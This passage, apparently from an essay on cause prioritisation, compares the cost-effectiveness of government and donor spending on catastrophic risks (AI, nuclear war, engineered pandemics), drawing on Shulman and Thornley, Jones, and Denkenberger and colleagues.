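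In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared AI safety with preparations for a disaster that shuts down industry. They thought AI safety was more important and deserved more money in total. But they estimated a 50% to 88% chance that about $40 million spent on disaster preparations would do more good per dollar than money spent on AI safety, because so few people were working on those preparations. They concluded that the benefits to the present generation alone would justify more money for both.

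### What a government would pay

Governments use a much more generous test than GiveWell's. American agencies estimate how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, for example by comparing the wages of safe and dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one expected life. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

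Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this test to events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's probabilities into a 17% chance of such an event over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. The table also shows what their proposed programme would spend on each hazard over ten years.

| Hazard | Chance over 100 years | Chance per decade | Spending over ten years |
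|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 1.05% | Up to $10 billion |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.51% | Up to $10 billion |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.30% | About $300 billion |

On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley round the programme's cost up to $400 billion and assume that it lowers the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate,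 the standard value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine the ways the next decade could go and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it relies on intuition. Their AI probability is also for existential catastrophe, which many people might survive, and their nuclear probability assumes that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people. Neither problem overturns their conclusion, because the margin is wide under their preferred assumptions.

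Jones reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. To get a rough lower bound on the right level of spending, he assumes that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01% of its current level, that this chance is 1%, and that the rest of an American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8% of national output. He compares this with the nearly 4% of output that Americans gave up in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. In January 2026 Gilson quoted him as saying that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

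A policy can pass this test and still be a poor choice for a donor. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is cheap by the Department of Transportation's standards. If people in other countries are counted too, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people at $80,000 each, and cutting it by 0.5 points saves 25 million at $16,000 each. A donor who cares equally about people everywhere could save more of them through health charities.

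The programme as a whole is a poor guide to spending on nuclear war or AI, though, because more than 90% of the money goes to preventing pandemics. The parts for nuclear war and AI are small enough that they might save lives as cheaply as health charities do. At $4,500 per life, $10 billion would have to save 2.2 million people, which means lowering the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.044 percentage points. On Ord's probabilities, the nuclear money would have to remove about 9% of that decade's nuclear risk, and the AI money about 4% of its AI risk. Both groups in the 2024 survey estimated that the crisis network alone would cut nuclear risk by more than 9%, but only if every nuclear-armed state took part, which money can't guarantee.

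In an online discussion of nuclear risk, Shulman said that the next donated dollar could save more living people if it went to reducing other dangers. He thought that an exceptionally effective way of preventing nuclear war would do better than GiveWell's charities, but that such opportunities were extremely scarce.
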